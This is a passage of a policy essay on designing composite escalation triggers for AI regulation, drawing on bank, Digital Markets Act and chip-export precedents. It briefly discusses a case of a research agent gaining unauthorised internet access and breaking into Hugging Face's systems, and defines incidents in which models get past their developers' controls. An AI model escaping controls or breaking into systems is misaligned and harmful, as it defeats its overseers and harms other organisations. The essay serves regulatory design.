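In March 2026 the Fed proposed averaging several indicators over the year, using daily or monthly values, and narrowing the score bands in its own version of the score. Narrower bands reduce the reward for window dressing. If each band were a fifth as wide and each step a fifth as high, crossing a threshold would cost the bank in the example €0.5 billion instead of €2.5 billion. The Basel Committee, which runs the international score, still used year-end data in its 2025 assessment.

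Averaging suits large, established banks, but it delayed the stricter rules for SVB. A trigger could escalate when either the latest value or the yearly average passes the threshold. Shrinking for a day would then not prevent escalation, and a fast-growing company would face it even while its average was still below the threshold. This would cause some false escalations after a temporary peak.

A laboratory cannot temporarily lower a model's training compute for a reporting date, a practice known as window dressing, because the total can only rise. The share of a laboratory's computers used for research, which California's SB 27 would cap, is easier to manipulate. If the state measured that share on a known day each month, a laboratory could pause its experiments that day.

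Banks just above a threshold seemed to window-dress less than banks just below one. Naylor and colleagues suggest that the banks above expected supervisors to use their discretion to move them back up if they dropped below it. If so, officials' power to override the number discourages manipulation even when they seldom use it. The European Commission's power to designate AI models below the compute threshold might have a similar effect, provided developers believe the Commission would use it.

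The Fed's proposal also deals with thresholds that go out of date. The Fed's version of the score uses fixed dollar amounts. Between 2019 and 2024, American banks' scores rose by 18% on that version but fell by 3% on the international one. The Fed would adjust the calculation every year for economic growth and inflation, without writing a new rule each time. A compute threshold would instead need to be lowered every year to allow for better algorithms, though nobody measures algorithmic progress nearly as well as national income.

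### Gatekeepers and rebuttal

The EU's Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law, places special duties on "gatekeepers", the large platforms through which businesses reach their customers. The legal test is whether a company has a significant impact on the EU market, runs a service that is an important gateway, and holds an entrenched position. Companies could argue about that for years, so the Act presumes it from size:

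> presumed gatekeeper = (EU turnover ≥ €7.5 billion OR market value ≥ €75 billion) AND same service in at least 3 member states AND ≥ 45 million monthly users in the EU AND ≥ 10,000 business users a year in the EU

The turnover and both user figures must hold for three years running. A company that meets the criteria has two months to notify the European Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate the service. The company may argue that, exceptionally, the service is not a gateway despite its size. If its arguments "manifestly call into question" the presumption, the Commission can open an investigation, which it aims to finish within five months. If they don't, the Commission can reject them at once. The AI Act's rebuttal process is similar, and its Annex XIII uses the same figure of 10,000 business users.

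Seven companies had notified the Commission by 3 July 2023, and a smaller group did so on 1 March 2024. These are the services whose owners contested the presumption, with the time from notification to decision for each.

| Service | Decision | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail, Outlook.com, Samsung's browser | Released without investigation | 2 months |
| iMessage, Bing, Edge, Microsoft Advertising | Released after investigation | 7 months |
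| TikTok | Rebuttal rejected, service designated | 2 months |
| TikTok Ads, X Ads | Released without investigation | 2½ months |
| X | Released after investigation | 7½ months |

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, argued that TikTok was a challenger to older social networks, that its European turnover was below the threshold, and that most of the company's market value came from China. The turnover argument did little to help, because a company can qualify on market value instead. Microsoft also described its three services as challengers, and it had the better case because Bing had trailed Google for more than a decade. TikTok had reached about half the size of Facebook or Instagram in the EU in only a few years, so being new did not show that it was unimportant.

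ByteDance challenged TikTok's gatekeeper designation in court in November 2023. The EU's General Court refused to suspend the designation in February 2024 and dismissed the case on 17 July, more than ten months after the Commission's decision. ByteDance appealed. TikTok had to comply with the Digital Markets Act from March, while the case was still pending. Apple, by contrast, had no gatekeeper duties for iMessage while the Commission investigated it. A company that persuades the Commission to open an investigation therefore gains five months without those duties, even if it is designated in the end.

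ByteDance later rebutted the presumption for TikTok Ads, which suggests that the Commission was judging the service rather than the company. By October 2024, 33 services had met the size criteria and the Commission had released ten of them. If the Commission's decisions are taken as correct, the presumption had a precision of about 70%.

The sensitivity of the Digital Markets Act's thresholds is unknown, because the European Commission has examined few services that fall below them. One was Apple's tablet operating system, iPadOS, which had eleven times the required number of business users but slightly too few end users. The Commission designated Apple a gatekeeper for iPadOS in April 2024, after an investigation of almost eight months.

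Apple also argued that its Safari browser was three separate browsers, one for each type of device, which would have made each one's user count smaller. The Commission treated them as one, and Article 13 of the Act forbids companies from splitting a service to stay below the thresholds. An AI law that counts compute model by model could include a similar clause, since a developer might train several specialised models and sell them as a single product.

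A seven-month wait is tolerable for a search engine that will still be in use next year, but a developer may replace an AI model sooner than that. Article 52 of the AI Act sets no deadline for the Commission to answer a rebuttal. If the presumption stands in the meantime, the public is protected, but the developer of a harmless model must meet the full duties until officials decide. A fixed period of, say, 30 working days, with only the lighter duties in force until it ends, would share the burden of delay more fairly.

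### Designing a chip around the rule

American export controls on AI chips are the clearest case of a company designing a product to fit a composite trigger. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced that anyone selling an advanced chip to China would need a licence, which it would normally refuse. A chip was covered if it met two conditions:

> licence required = P ≥ 4,800 AND interconnect ≥ 600 gigabytes per second

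P stands for processing performance, the number of operations per second (in trillions) multiplied by the number of bits in each. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its P is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Interconnect is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and it matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. The interconnect condition avoided false escalations, such as restricting powerful gaming chips that were not built to work in large groups.

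Nvidia put a modified A100, the A800, on the Chinese market within about a month. A modified H100, the H800, followed in March 2023.

| Chip | P | Interconnect (GB per second) | Licence under the 2022 rule | Licence under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
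| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

To bring the H100 below the processing limit, Nvidia would have had to give up about 70% of its performance. Slowing the interconnect left each chip as fast as before and made it less efficient only in large groups. The company needed to fail just one condition, so it chose the one that customers would miss least. With c₁, c₂ and so on for the cost of getting below each limit that a product exceeds:

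> cost of escaping an "and" rule = the smallest of c₁, c₂, ...
>
> cost of escaping an "or" rule = c₁ + c₂ + ...

Suppose that losing the Chinese market would cost a designer $6 billion, that a slower processor would cost it $4 billion in sales, and that a slower interconnect would cost $0.5 billion. Under the "and" rule, the designer can slow only the interconnect, which costs $0.5 billion and saves $5.5 billion overall. Under an "or" rule, it would have to slow both, at a cost of $4.5 billion, and would save only $1.5 billion. Adding a third condition with "and" never makes the rule more expensive to avoid, and makes it cheaper to avoid if the new condition is the cheapest to fail. The earlier calculations on combining signals don't include this effect because they are based on the assumption that nobody responds to the rule.

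The modified chips were still good enough to train one of the strongest open models of the time, V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, using software its engineers wrote to work around the slower connections. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6ND formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

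The Commerce Department dropped the interconnect condition on 17 October 2023, a year after the first rule. The main test became:

> licence required = P ≥ 4,800 OR (P ≥ 1,600 AND P per square millimetre of chip ≥ 5.92)

The density condition makes it harder to replace one large chip with several small ones. A lower tier applied lighter rules to chips somewhat below these limits. The rule covered the A800 and the H800, but by then Nvidia's Chinese customers had been able to buy the A800 for most of a year.

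Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a P of 2,368, just below the lower tier's threshold of 2,400 for a chip of its density. Interconnect speed no longer counted, so Nvidia restored it to 900 GB/s. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the original H100. The 2023 rule did not measure memory speed, which is valuable for running a finished model because the chip has to reread the model's parameters for each new token.

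In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too, then agreed that summer to grant licences. Under a rule that the Commerce Department issued in January 2026, exports of advanced chips to China still need a licence, but the department considers applications case by case for chips below two limits:

> normally refused = P ≥ 21,000 OR memory bandwidth ≥ 6,500 gigabytes per second

Sellers must also have the chips tested independently in the United States, and may ship to China no more than half the volume they sell to American customers. The limits change often, so exporters should check the current text. They are far higher than in 2023 because the government decided to allow more sales, which was a policy choice separate from trigger design. The test is better designed than in 2022 because a chip must now fall below both limits and memory speed counts.

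The upper levels of the FRONTIER Act apply only when both revenue and AI spending exceed their limits, and the 2022 chip rule also required two criteria to be met together. Cutting research spending would hurt a laboratory's models, but a laboratory funded by investors could delay sales with little harm to itself and avoid these levels by staying below the revenue limit.

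## Building an escalation rule and testing it on known cases

A company could escape the 2022 chip rule by failing whichever condition was easiest to fail. An escalation rule for AI should avoid that weakness without sending every model to the regulator for a full examination. The three-level rule below illustrates one way to do this. Legislators and researchers have proposed most of its parts, but nobody has proposed the whole rule, and its numbers are only starting points for debate. Each level requires better evidence than the one below it because it imposes heavier duties.

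### Level 1: confidential registration

A developer registers with the regulator if it passes either of two lines:

> register = training compute > 10^25 OR AI research spending > $1 billion a year

Both tests count planned amounts as well as actual ones. The compute figure comes from the EU AI Act. The spending test comes from the sample legal text in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. Counting planned spending means the rule covers a fast-growing laboratory immediately, which SB 53's revenue test does not do.

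*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) also recommends independent thresholds for cost and compute, so that meeting either one is enough. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), covers only developers that have both trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Requiring only one of the two suits a first level better, because registering is a small burden and the regulator may never look again at a model it misses here. An either-or rule also covers a developer that spends $1.5 billion a year on a family of models trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP each, which no American rule covers.

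A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has remedies for this, such as the common-control tests in banking, and that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious.

The developer would register when it commits chips to a training run, the first of the three notices that Erben and colleagues recommend. It would then file an update every quarter, and another within four business days of any material change. That schedule comes from ARI, which borrows it from American securities law and applies it only to the automation of AI research. ARI would keep the filings confidential and would never penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone.

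Erben and colleagues also suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute, in order to catch false reports. An outlier whose compute was reported accurately would be just as useful to a regulator, because it would show that the compute threshold was out of date.

### Level 2: outside testing

At the second level, evaluators from outside the company test the model:

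> outside tests = at least two of (compute > 10^25, capability score above the line, reportable incident) OR grave incident OR dangerous-capability finding

The capability score is a general index like the one Hobbhahn and colleagues propose. Their worked example uses GPT-4o as the reference model. To save work, they would skip the rest of the testing for a model that does poorly on individual benchmarks. The developer runs these tests by a fixed date, and the rule counts a missing result as positive.

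A reportable incident is any event in which a model gets past its developer's controls or causes real harm. One such event is weak evidence, so it escalates the model only if there is a second signal. A grave incident is enough on its own. The law would list examples of grave incidents, such as a death, the theft of a frontier model's weights, or an agent breaking into another organisation's computers.

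A dangerous-capability finding is a specific result, such as a trial showing that novices get much further with a weapons protocol when the model helps them. It works like the risk-specific thresholds that Brundage and colleagues suggest. Ball and Ramakrishnan generally oppose capability triggers but accept that one might be reasonable for a model that clearly shows highly dangerous abilities, if legislators word it cautiously.

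Both bypass criteria apply to every developer, registered or not. Otherwise, a small company's biology model could never reach Level 2, even if there were alarming evidence about it.

### Level 3: restrictions

The third level can limit a model's release or its use inside the company:

> restrictions = dangerous-capability finding AND confirmation by a second evaluator

Compute plays no part here, which fits Heim and Koessler's view of it as a first filter and Koessler and colleagues' preference for capability thresholds. The European Commission already has powers this severe. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

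The idea of a second evaluator comes from ARI's blueprint. Government examiners would do all the work at first. Once enough accredited private verifiers existed, each developer would face two examiners for each type of risk, one from the government and one private. Later both could be private, with the government assigning one of them. A marked difference between the two assessments would prompt a review.

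Requiring a second evaluator to confirm each finding is an "and" rule, so it removes false findings but also loses some true ones. Suppose the first evaluator detects 80% of dangerous abilities and wrongly reports one in 5% of harmless models. The second evaluator knows what the first one found and only has to reproduce it, which is easier than discovering it. If it reproduces 95% of true findings, the pair detects 76% of dangerous abilities. If an equally good second evaluator searched independently instead, both would detect only 64%. The two should not share prompts and tools, or they may repeat the same mistake.

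Confirmation also takes time. For imminent dangers, ARI would let named senior officials issue an emergency order that takes effect immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it.

### Ways out

A rule that only escalates will eventually have every model at the top level. The illustration therefore needs several working parts.

| Part | Setting in the illustration | Closest precedent |
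|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | Regulator answers within 30 working days | AI Act, which sets no deadline |
| Expiry of a clean test | 6 months, or at the next major update | Brundage and colleagues |
| Expiry of restrictions | 6 months, unless a new test supports them | ARI's emergency orders |
| Exit line | 5 points below the entry line, on two tests running | The Federal Reserve's bank categories |
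| Revision of the lines | Every 6 months, in either direction | Erben and colleagues |
| Limit on workload | As many full tests as staff can do well | Erben and colleagues |

In the illustration, if the regulator misses its deadline for answering a rebuttal, the escalation stands, but the developer can go straight to court. If the escalation lapsed instead, a developer could escape it by filing more material than the regulator could review in time, whereas making it final would give officials no reason to answer. Until the deadline, only Level 1 duties apply, except in bypass cases.

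Audit findings and restrictions both expire. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. A clean result from March means little if the developer gave the model new tools in May. Restrictions lapse so that officials have to produce new evidence to keep them. After six months, defenders may have repaired a weakness that attackers could exploit, even though the model's dangerous ability remains. Neither form of expiry helps with open-weight models, since nobody can recall the released copies.

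ARI would also end its scheme after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Singer and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, which is the best argument for such a clause. But if algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about ten-million-fold before the scheme expired. The regular reviews ARI requires of its compute threshold therefore matter much more than the end date.

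The separate exit line stops a model from moving back and forth between levels because of measurement error. Suppose the entry line is 140 points, a model's true ability is exactly 140, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 points. With a single line, every new test would have an even chance of changing the model's level. With an exit line at 135, a test would fall below the line by chance only about once in 160 attempts, and the rule requires two such results in a row to lower the model's level. Similarly, under the Federal Reserve's 2019 rule, a bank enters a size category based on its average assets over four quarters, but leaves only after its assets are below the line in all four quarters.

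An exit line does nothing for training compute, which never falls. A model can lose that signal only if the regulator raises the line.

### What 36 people can test

The Commission's unit for evaluating these models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan. Suppose 24 of them test models, in four teams of six. If a full evaluation takes a team ten weeks and each team works 45 weeks a year, the unit can finish 18 evaluations a year. If the teams also had to confirm six findings from outside testers, at five weeks each, they could finish 15.

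This is close to what Level 2 would need, at least with invented figures. In the earlier example of 100 models, the two-of-three rule escalated about 11 if errors were independent, and about 16 if false alarms from the compute and capability signals had a correlation of 0.4. A compute-only trigger would send more than twice as many for testing.

When more models qualify than the teams can test, the cap should limit tests, not escalations. The teams test bypass cases first, and the regulator ranks the rest by weighted score. A model in the queue stays at Level 2 and keeps interim precautions, such as isolation from the internet. If the cap removed the sixteenth model from the list, that model would be treated as safe only because there were too few staff to test it. The regulator should also publish the length of the queue so that legislators can see how the shortage delays testing.

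The unit could save time on minor updates by reusing the result from a version it has already tested, provided the update scores no higher than that version and gets no new tools. Brundage and colleagues note that Europe's Code of Practice has criteria for "similarly safe" models.

Hiring outside testers is of limited help because there are few of them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised safety evaluators for frontier AI numbered a few hundred full-time staff. METR had between 21 and 50, and Britain's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. They warn that a law requiring more audits than these people could do might encourage auditors to produce poor ones. ARI expects its own government examiners to be limited by time sooner than by skill.

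More staff would raise the cap. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the Commission was facing criticism for enforcing the AI Act too slowly and giving the work too few resources. If a trigger were designed for 200 evaluators and only 36 were available, most of the cases it flagged would have to wait for review.

### Five cases

The comparison shows how this rule and three simpler ones would have treated real models. Two of the simpler rules use only compute, with thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The third uses only capability, with a threshold of 140 points on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, where GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149. A question mark means the entry is a guess because the input is unpublished.

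| Model | Compute above 10^25 | Compute above 10^26 | Capability above 140 | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | Yes | Probably (?) | No | None known |
| o3 (2025) | Probably (?) | Unknown (?) | Yes | None known |
| A frontier Claude model (2026) | Probably (?) | No | Probably (?) | Unknown (?) |
| Inflection-2 (2023) | Yes, just | No | Almost certainly not (?) | None known |
| Hugging Face research model (2026) | Probably (?) | Unknown (?) | Probably (?) | Yes |

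Inflection-2, a language model from the start-up Inflection AI, is the old model just above the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. In July 2024 Heim and Koessler described it as the only model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported exceeding that figure. The Claude model is unnamed because Anthropic has not said which of its 2026 releases used less than 10^26 operations.

The next table gives the verdicts. Its second column is a judgement about whether ten weeks of outside testing would have been worthwhile, and others might disagree.

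| Model | Worth testing? | 10^25 line | 10^26 line | Capability only | Three-level rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | No | Escalates | Escalates (?) | Does not | Level 1 |
| o3 | Yes | Escalates (?) | Unknown (?) | Escalates | Level 2 (?) |
| Claude model | Yes | Escalates (?) | Does not | Escalates (?) | Level 2 (?) |
| Inflection-2 | No | Escalates | Does not | Does not (?) | Level 1 (?) |
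| Research model | Yes | Escalates (?) | Unknown (?) | Escalates, if tested (?) | Level 2 |

The 10^26 line does worst. It probably catches GPT-4.5, which was large but weaker than o3, and it misses the Claude model. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it would have caught o3. Ball and Ramakrishnan made the same point in 2025, adding that the smaller "mini" versions of OpenAI's reasoning models were unlikely to have crossed it. The 10^25 line probably catches every model, including the two that did not need testing.

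The three-level rule gets all five cases right if the guesses are correct. So does the capability-only rule, provided that somebody has tested each model. On these cases, adding compute and incidents to a good capability test does not improve accuracy. The composite rule does help decide which models to test, and it can be applied to models without a test result.

The result for Claude is the least certain. Anthropic says many of its models used considerably less than 10^26 operations, and if this one used less than 10^25, it would have only one signal and stay at Level 1. Scheduled revision would probably lower the compute threshold enough to include this model, because a threshold that stood at 10^25 in January 2025 and fell sixfold a year would have reached 1.7 × 10^24 by January 2026.

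The research model shows how an ordinary incident can trigger escalation before a serious one occurs. OpenAI would have registered because of its spending. An agent's first unauthorised access to the internet, on 26 May, would have counted as a reportable incident. Compute above the threshold would have been a second signal, so the model could have reached Level 2 in early June, more than a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. But this assumes that OpenAI's staff would have reported an event that some of them had noticed but not treated as urgent. It also assumes a law that covers unreleased models.

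Even then, a ten-week evaluation that began in early June would have ended in August, after the break-in, so only the interim precautions could have prevented it.

Passing these five cases is weak evidence that the rule works. They were already famous as examples of what compute thresholds get wrong, so a rule built with them in mind would be expected to pass. The capability threshold is set at 140 because that separates GPT-4.5 from o3. At 135, both the capability-only rule and the three-level rule would have escalated GPT-4.5. A capability rule based on OpenAI's own thresholds would have missed o3, which the company judged to be below its High level in every category it tracked. Even if the five cases had been chosen at random, a perfect score would be compatible with a true accuracy of 48%. A fairer test would fix the rule now and apply it to the next 20 models that developers register,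 with judges who do not know which models the rule escalated.

### The case for a single number

A reader may reasonably prefer a single compute threshold, because the law would fit in one sentence and a company could tell whether it applied before spending anything on training.

The economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow gave the classic analysis of this choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule, such as a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, specifies what the law requires before anyone acts. Under a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a judge or official decides afterwards. Rules take more work to write, while standards take more work each time somebody applies them or gets legal advice. A rule is therefore better when the same question comes up often.

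In an invented example, a rule costs €10 million to prepare and €10,000 per case, while a standard costs €1 million to prepare and €500,000 per case. The rule becomes cheaper after about 18 cases. A rule is therefore much cheaper for deciding whether an AI law covers a developer, since thousands of developers have to ask that question.

The cost of testing is another reason to use a single number. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) argues that without a filter like a compute threshold, a regulator would have to run thousands of dangerous-capability evaluations on models that clearly pose no risk. Many start-ups, unlike large companies, could not afford them. Caputo (2025) adds that when progress came from ever larger training runs, governments could track the resources going into them, roughly predict the next advance, and prepare for it.

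A single number, such as a total of 3 × 10^25 operations, is also harder for developers to dispute than the choice of benchmarks, the weights or the seriousness of an incident. It protects them from officials' discretion too. ARI complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. A company in that position might welcome a crude threshold that everyone can read.

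The best argument for a compute threshold is that it gives developers no reason to avoid looking for dangerous properties. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law triggered by such a property does give them a reason not to look for it, and that the public depends on developers to look.

Compute thresholds are harder to apply than this suggests. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count operations twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point. They also ask what counts as training if a model goes on learning after release. It is also unclear whether the law should cover a new model trained below the threshold using a more efficient design that a covered model discovered. States could answer these questions differently, so the same model might be covered in one state and exempt in another.

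Certainty is also less useful when the number measures the wrong thing. The Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, uses the term "governance misspecification" for a legal rule that relies unsuccessfully on a proxy. A 10^26 threshold gives Anthropic certainty, but it exempts some of the most capable models in the world.

### What the first level keeps, and what it loses

The usual reply is that a simple first level preserves most of these advantages. Transformer itself defends a two-stage system, in which compute determines which models are tested and only the test results can lead to restrictions. Under the three-level rule, nearly every developer compares two figures with two thresholds and finds that it need not register. Questions that are expensive to answer arise only for the about 15 models a year that reach Level 2, whose developers can generally afford lawyers.

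Kaplow's argument supports this division. Thousands of companies ask whether they are covered, so a fixed rule should answer that question. The question of whether a particular ability is dangerous enough to restrict may arise five times a year, each time in a different form. Under the invented costs, a detailed rule for that question would take almost four years to recover its cost, and by then the technology would have made it obsolete.

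Kaplow also points out that a rule can be complicated and a standard simple. The two-of-three count is still a rule, because an official who knows the three inputs has no choice about the result. Annex XIII of the AI Act, which lists seven criteria without weights, is a standard. Most complaints that composite triggers give officials too much freedom are about lists like this one.

However, the reply fails in several places. Knowing that it must register gives a frontier laboratory little certainty. The laboratory wants to know whether outsiders will spend ten weeks testing its next model, and it cannot find out until it receives the capability score, shortly before the planned release. An early provisional score would help, but the score can change during post-training.

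Small developers also lose some certainty, because the bypass criteria apply to them. A start-up far below both lines could still reach Level 2 after one grave incident, and deciding what counts as "grave" takes judgment, however many examples the law lists. Removing the bypass would restore that certainty, but it seems a bad trade because the most dangerous small models could then avoid escalation.

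Registration also doesn't solve the incentive problem. Counting a missing test as positive gives developers a reason to run the required tests, but not optional experiments that might reveal something worse, since a dangerous-capability finding sends the model to Level 2 immediately. Under ARI's promise not to penalise truthful disclosure, developers who report such a finding avoid a fine but still face ten weeks of testing. A regulator could reduce this disincentive by moving models whose developers report their own findings to the front of the queue, so that they would at least face a shorter delay than if someone else discovered the problem.
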